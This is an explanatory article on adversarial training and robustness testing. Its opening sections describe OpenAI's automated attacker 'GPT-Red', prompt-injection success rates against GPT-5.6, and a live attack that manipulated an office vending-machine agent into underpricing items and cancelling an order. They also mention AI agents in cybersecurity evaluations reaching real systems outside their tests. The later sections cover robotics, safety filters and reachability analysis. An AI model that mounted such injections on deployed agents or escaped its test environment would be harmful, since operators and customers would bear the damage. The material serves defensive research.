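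The final training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent main models. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier red-teaming competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. Both attacked an older model, GPT-5.1.

Much of this lead may come from being able to test and revise attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

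OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The measured robustness of this model depends heavily on the test:

- It resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, once the researchers corrected one grading error.
- When GPT-Red devised new attacks for the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself instead of hiding text in a file or web page.
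- On attacks and tasks deliberately kept out of training, including all coding tasks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

The held-out tests are the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. In one, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The company says the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer and that it did not simply refuse more requests.

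All these results come from the developer. GPT-Red also finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6, so it had not trained against that model. It could still revise its attacks after seeing how the model responded, which makes it a better test than a fixed list of attacks. In Go, further training against new defenders revealed weaknesses in them, even though they had learned to beat their earlier opponents. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as far from solved.

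Wallace and colleagues say that Anthropic has also used reinforcement learning to make its Claude models resist malicious inputs, but they give no figures for its effect.

### Containing the adversary

A program that learns to find weaknesses can also be dangerous. The attackers in CAGE Challenge Scenario 2 can act only inside a simplified simulation, but a language-model agent with working tools may be able to affect real computers. In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity evaluations reached real systems outside their tests.

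Preventing this takes technical limits on what the adversary can reach, and they have to hold even if it looks for a way round them. A written threat model is not enough. Neither is a rule that gives the adversary no reward for an invalid attack, because the program applies the rule after the adversary has acted. Testers should also check the limits before the adversary starts, since an error in the set-up could turn a test into a real attack.

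As precautions, Du and Kiekintveld separated the copies of their emulated network from one another, put the defender's controls where the attacker could not reach them, and ran everything on internal infrastructure. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models so that outsiders cannot use the skills GPT-Red has learned.

Isolating a security test can make it less realistic. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent, changed the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order and underprice a new product, and cancelled another customer's order. The test showed that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system, and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses. The potential damage was small, and the company had chosen the target. For a hospital or a bank, an isolated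 copy would be a safer place to start, although it might lack the weakness an attacker would use.

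## How can one tell whether a system has been hardened?

In Go, and in Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection, defenders that had learned to beat old attacks still lost to new ones designed against the finished system. Several studies of power grids and computer networks did not try new attacks on the finished defender, so they show only that it beat an opponent it already knew. To find out whether a defender has become robust, a tester has to stop training it and search for failures again.

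A defender can score well against its training adversary without having been hardened. It may have learned only that opponent's habits, like the robot that leans north because the wind always blew from there, or the adversary may never have learned to attack well. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a low score is also ambiguous, because it may reflect a weak defender rather than a strong adversary.

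During development, engineers normally choose settings, such as the learning rate, by keeping the ones that produce the highest reward. In adversarial training, this can favour the run with the weakest adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues instead chose settings by how well the defender handled robots with altered mass and friction. They then trained ten defenders with those settings and tested them on eight tasks they had not used to choose the settings.

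### Defences that fell to new attacks

Researchers in image recognition have trusted some defences too early. In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that presented defences said, without a formal proof, to resist attackers with full access to the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine relied on making the network's gradients useless to an attacker. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

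Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the picture reaches the network. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the slope then has no direction to move in. But a change that pushes enough pixels past a rounding threshold can still fool the network.

Athalye and colleagues got round this kind of defence by applying the real rounding to the picture but calculating the slope as if the rounding did nothing. The calculated slope is slightly wrong at each step of the attack but good enough over many steps. Against defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the slope over many random alterations. When a defence used such a long chain of calculation that the slope shrank to nothing or grew without limit, they rewrote the problem in different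 variables.

Four of the seven defences ended with 0% accuracy, and the others with 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the papers had combined them with adversarial training. The two papers that did not rely on useless gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, close to what they had reported, and the other paper's network kept 15%. This is good evidence for adversarial training when the attack used in training is strong. Athalye and colleagues add that training against changes measured in one way gives only limited protection against changes measured in another.

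They also list five signs that an attack is searching badly:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

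Most of these signs also apply to control. For example, if random line cuts cause more blackouts than a trained adversary, the adversary is poorly trained. But a weak adversary can show none of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not catch every defence that merely hides its gradients.

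A learning adversary can also get stuck because its reward gives it too little guidance, as happened to one of the attackers trained against the network defender KEEP. The tester therefore has to put as much effort into the attack as the developer put into the defence.

### A test protocol

These failures suggest a test with five parts. The defender stays frozen throughout.

1. Train fresh adversaries from several starting points. An adversary that continues from the last one used in training finds variations on known attacks cheaply, but it may never look elsewhere. One that starts from random parameters is more likely to find a different weakness. Repetition matters because any search can fail. If each has a 30% chance of finding a certain weakness, a single search misses it 70% of the time, while ten independent ones all miss it only 3% of the time.
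2. Report the compute spent on the attack relative to the compute spent on the defence. Without this, "no attack succeeded" may only mean that nobody tried for long. The report should also say whether the defence's compute includes its original training, which makes a large difference to the ratio for the fresh adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained.
3. Apply a kind of disturbance that the training adversary could not produce. An adversary that only interferes with a robot's actions, for example, cannot imitate every change in mass or friction. If the defender copes with these changes as well, it has probably learned more than how to counter one type of attack.
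4. Measure ordinary performance, including how much of the task the defender completes, because a defender can look safe by doing very little.
5. Give a baseline the same extra training, either without an adversary or with random disturbances, as the power-grid researchers did. Otherwise the improvement may come from more practice. The adversary's own practice should count as part of the cost.

Suppose an attack makes a robot fall in 40% of runs before hardening and 2% afterwards. New adversaries then make the hardened robot fall in 30% of runs, and make a robot given the same amount of extra ordinary training fall in 33%. Hardening has almost eliminated falls under the original attack, but against new attacks it is only three percentage points better than ordinary training. A paper that reported only the drop from 40% to 2% would be very misleading.

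Testers should also repeat the whole experiment with several defenders trained from different random starts. A difference of three points means little if two defenders trained the same way differ by ten.

### Adversary or random variation?

Domain randomization is the most important baseline because it is simpler than minimax training and needs no second agent. It aims to improve the average result, whereas minimax training aims to improve the worst one.

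*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that average performance is a reasonable target when engineers know, or can check, that good average results in training carry over to real use. This target can be unacceptable when safety or regulation requires good performance in rare conditions that barely affect the average and that nobody can test well enough.

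Adversarial training tends to do better when the test concentrates on bad cases. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, trained controllers to keep a simulated car on a road and away from obstacles. In tests with worst-case disturbances, the controller trained on random disturbances quickly became less safe as the permitted disturbance grew, while the one trained against a strong adversary stayed close to the best possible result. Preparing the adversary took a separate training run, so giving both controllers the same amount of practice would not have meant equal compute.

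*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) measured how often controllers stayed within safety limits when the environment changed. Controllers trained with domain randomization did so in 76% of test cases, less often than those trained with adversarial training or the paper's own method. Domain randomization also depended on the engineer knowing which parameter to vary. When training varied a different parameter from the one that changed in the test, it was little better than ordinary safe training.

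In experiments on humanoid robots, *Keep on Going* limited random and adversarial disturbances to the same types and maximum size. The adversarially trained policies were more robust, and random disturbances did not lower their success rate. Equal limits make the comparison fairer, though they don't equalize compute.

Random variation can also be enough. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) added disturbances to the forces at a humanoid's joints during training, with no opponent choosing them. The policy handled motor behaviour that the simulator had never modelled, and it worked on a real humanoid, TOCABI, without further training. But the way disturbances are added matters. In the same experiments, another method that injected disturbances did worse than standard domain randomization. The paper suggests that this method may have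 applied them inconsistently, which left a mismatch between training and testing.

Few comparisons of adversarial training with randomization use equal compute, and those that come closest have mixed results. Randomization over a well-chosen range matched or beat training against populations of adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments. In the study of small aircraft, adversarial training overtook randomization only after a long run. Results also differed between Lee and Lee's two balancing tasks.

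The result seems to depend mainly on what the engineer knows and how much training the adversary gets. Random sampling is often enough when the engineer can specify what will vary. An adversary is more useful when failures require an unusual sequence of events, or when a real opponent will look for them.

Either method can take less training than the other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) reports that randomization learned more slowly and less stably on tasks with a four-legged robot, because a single policy had to handle very different environments. The paper's method trains in one environment and calculates the effect of the worst change within a learned range. The paper suggests combining the two, so that randomization can cover a narrower range for the same robustness.

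### When the adversary exploits the simulator

An adversary can exploit anything that makes the defender fail, including errors in the simulator. Suppose a simulator updates a robot's position 100 times a second. A foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres between updates, so it may end up inside the floor before the simulator registers contact. The simulator may then push it out with a very large force. An adversary that learns to trigger this error can throw the robot into the air, and the defender may learn to take slow, cautious steps to avoid an event that cannot happen on a real floor.

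An adversary with an unrealistic budget can cause similar trouble without any software error. Dong and colleagues describe one that can set a helicopter's physical properties to impossible values. Training then trades performance in real flight for performance in conditions that no helicopter will meet. Random sampling may produce the same impossible cases, but an adversary seeks them out and makes them a large part of training.

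Adversarial training can still narrow the simulation gap when the adversary's disturbances resemble the simulator's actual errors. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) concludes that adversarial training can reduce errors in how the simulator models motors, sensors and motion, and that domain randomization reduces every kind of gap. This makes sense because randomization can vary anything the simulator represents, while the adversary controls only what its designers give it.

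Engineers can guard against impossible cases by basing the adversary's budget on measurements, as the aircraft study did with flight data. They can also replay each important failure in a second simulator, or safely on the real system, before training on it. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, but it needs an explanation before engineers train on it.

### What would count as a guarantee?

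A test protocol can find failures but cannot prove that none remain, because an untried adversary may succeed where the others failed. Reachability analysis instead computes every state from which a system can stay safe under any disturbance within a stated limit.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 4 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 3 metres per second every second on a good road, but by as little as 2 on a slippery one. On a good road it needs 4²/(2 × 3), or about 2.7 metres, to stop. In the worst case it needs 4²/(2 × 2), or 4 metres. A car 3 metres from the wall would therefore pass a test on a good road, but it is outside the robust safe set because it could hit the wall on a slippery one.

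For more complicated systems, engineers calculate a safety value V for each state x:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }.

Here g(x) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, u is the controller's action and d is the disturbance. V is the margin that the controller can maintain from then on, even against the worst possible disturbance. If V is at least zero in a given state, the system can stay safe from there. This formula is called the Isaacs equation, after Rufus Isaacs, who also studied the homicidal chauffeur problem.

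A computer can solve the equation on a grid of states, but only for systems described by a few numbers. With 40 grid points for each number, a system described by five numbers needs about 100 million points, and a four-legged robot described by 36 would need about 5 × 10⁵⁷. According to Hsu and colleagues, grid methods reach their limit at about six numbers.

The ISAACS method approximates the solution through adversarial training. It trains a controller, an adversary and a third network that estimates V, and updates the adversary more often than the controller. It also keeps a ranked collection of past adversaries and draws opponents from it, so the controller doesn't overfit to the latest one.

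Hsu and colleagues tested a learned controller against a learned adversary on a simulated car. The car's state has only five numbers, so they could compare the results with a grid solution of about 91 million values and measure what the adversary missed. The learned controller failed to stay safe from 10.4% of the states where the best controller would have stayed safe. Simulations against the learned adversary wrongly labelled as safe 12% of the states where the learned controller failed in the true worst case. Most systems are too large for such a check, so a tester would not know the size of this error.

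### Safety filters

Hsu and colleagues therefore don't rely on the learned adversary for their guarantee. They use the learned controller as a fallback inside a safety filter, a program that checks another controller's actions while the system runs and overrides the dangerous ones. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by a fixed number of steps under the fallback controller.
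2. Calculate a region around this path that contains every state that any permitted disturbance could produce.
3. Allow the action if the region avoids every failure and the fallback stays within the car's control limits.
4. Otherwise, follow the last fallback plan that passed the check.

A poor fallback controller makes this filter more cautious, because fewer plans pass. If the filter relied on an adversary instead, a poor one would be more dangerous, since it could make an unsafe plan look safe.

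Hsu and colleagues tested several filters from 395 starting states where the main controller alone would have crashed the car but the learned fallback could prevent it. With a look-ahead of 50 steps, or five seconds, the filter with the guarantee, which considered every disturbance, kept the car safe in 100% of runs. A filter that simulated only the learned adversary achieved 99% and intervened less often. A filter that relied on the sign of the estimated V achieved 94%. It also reached 100% with a small extra margin, but somebody would have to tune that margin for each system.

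The guarantee is also limited in time. Once a plan passes the check, the car is safe for at least one step longer than the look-ahead. A longer guarantee requires the plan to end in a state where the car can certainly stay safe, such as stopped clear of traffic.

The proof assumes that the filter has the car's full state, every failure condition, a correct model of the car's motion, and a true upper limit on disturbances. It also assumes a limit on the errors from simplifying the car's equations. In the experiments, Hsu and colleagues allowed for these errors by enlarging the disturbance limit by 5%. In the braking example, if the road reduced braking by 1.5 instead of 1, the car would need 5.3 metres to stop, and a filter built for the smaller disturbance would wrongly classify 4.5 metres as safe.

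Larger systems make it harder to check every disturbance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put a learned adversary inside a filter for a simulated four-legged robot described by 36 numbers. At each step, their filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)),

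where Q is the safety value after action u and disturbance d, and β sets how much of the present value the action must preserve. If β requires 90%, a robot with a safety value of 1.0 may drop to 0.9 in one step but no lower. The filter therefore starts to correct the robot early, instead of taking over at the last moment.

In 50 trials with pushes of up to 50 newtons, the robot stayed safe in 100% of them with this filter, 38% with one that took over at the last moment, and 16% with no filter. The last-moment filter also switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress.

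These figures make the result look more certain than it is, because the pushes came from the same learned adversary that the new filter used to predict disturbances. A newly trained adversary might make the filter fail. Even against the original one, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. Oh and colleagues ran a stronger test on a simple pendulum, calculating the worst disturbance separately for each filter, and all three filters passed.

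Their guarantee for the learned filter is local, covering only disturbance policies close to the learned one. The training method in *MAGICS* (2024) has a similar limit, since the proof shows convergence only to a local solution. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses that method to build filters for robots that compete with each other, and describes it as an approximation to the exact analysis. Oh and colleagues recommend checking a learned filter after training, either with statistical tests or by simulating possible futures while the robot runs.

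### Trials on real robots

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) trained a safety filter against simulated pushes of up to 30 newtons on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In 1,000 simulated runs per filter, the robot rarely crossed with a filter that only avoided failure. It often crossed with a second filter, but that filter did not require it to stay safe after landing. The new filter added this requirement and succeeded significantly more often than either. A real Go2 also crossed, landed and stayed up, which shows that the behaviour transferred to hardware, but the evidence about deliberate pushes comes from simulation.

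To measure how much an adversary helps with transfer, researchers would need to train one system against the adversary and another without it, and run the same test on both in simulation and on hardware. They could then compare how much performance each system loses between simulation and hardware.

A trial in *LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested what happens when an obstacle moves differently than it did in training. A Go2 robot had to visit four points while avoiding a small drone. In training, the simulated drone flew in a straight line at constant speed, but in the trial the real one turned towards the robot at random moments. The paper's own filter, LEAP, had the best safety record and left the robot closest to its final point after 30 seconds. A filter based on reachability analysis came second. In one run, the drone turned into the robot's path and the robot with the reachability filter hit it,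 while the robot with LEAP avoided it.

The collision does not contradict reachability analysis, whose guarantee covers only the motion and disturbances in the model. An external tracking system located both machines, so the trial also left out a common source of error, the robot's detection of the drone with its own sensors.
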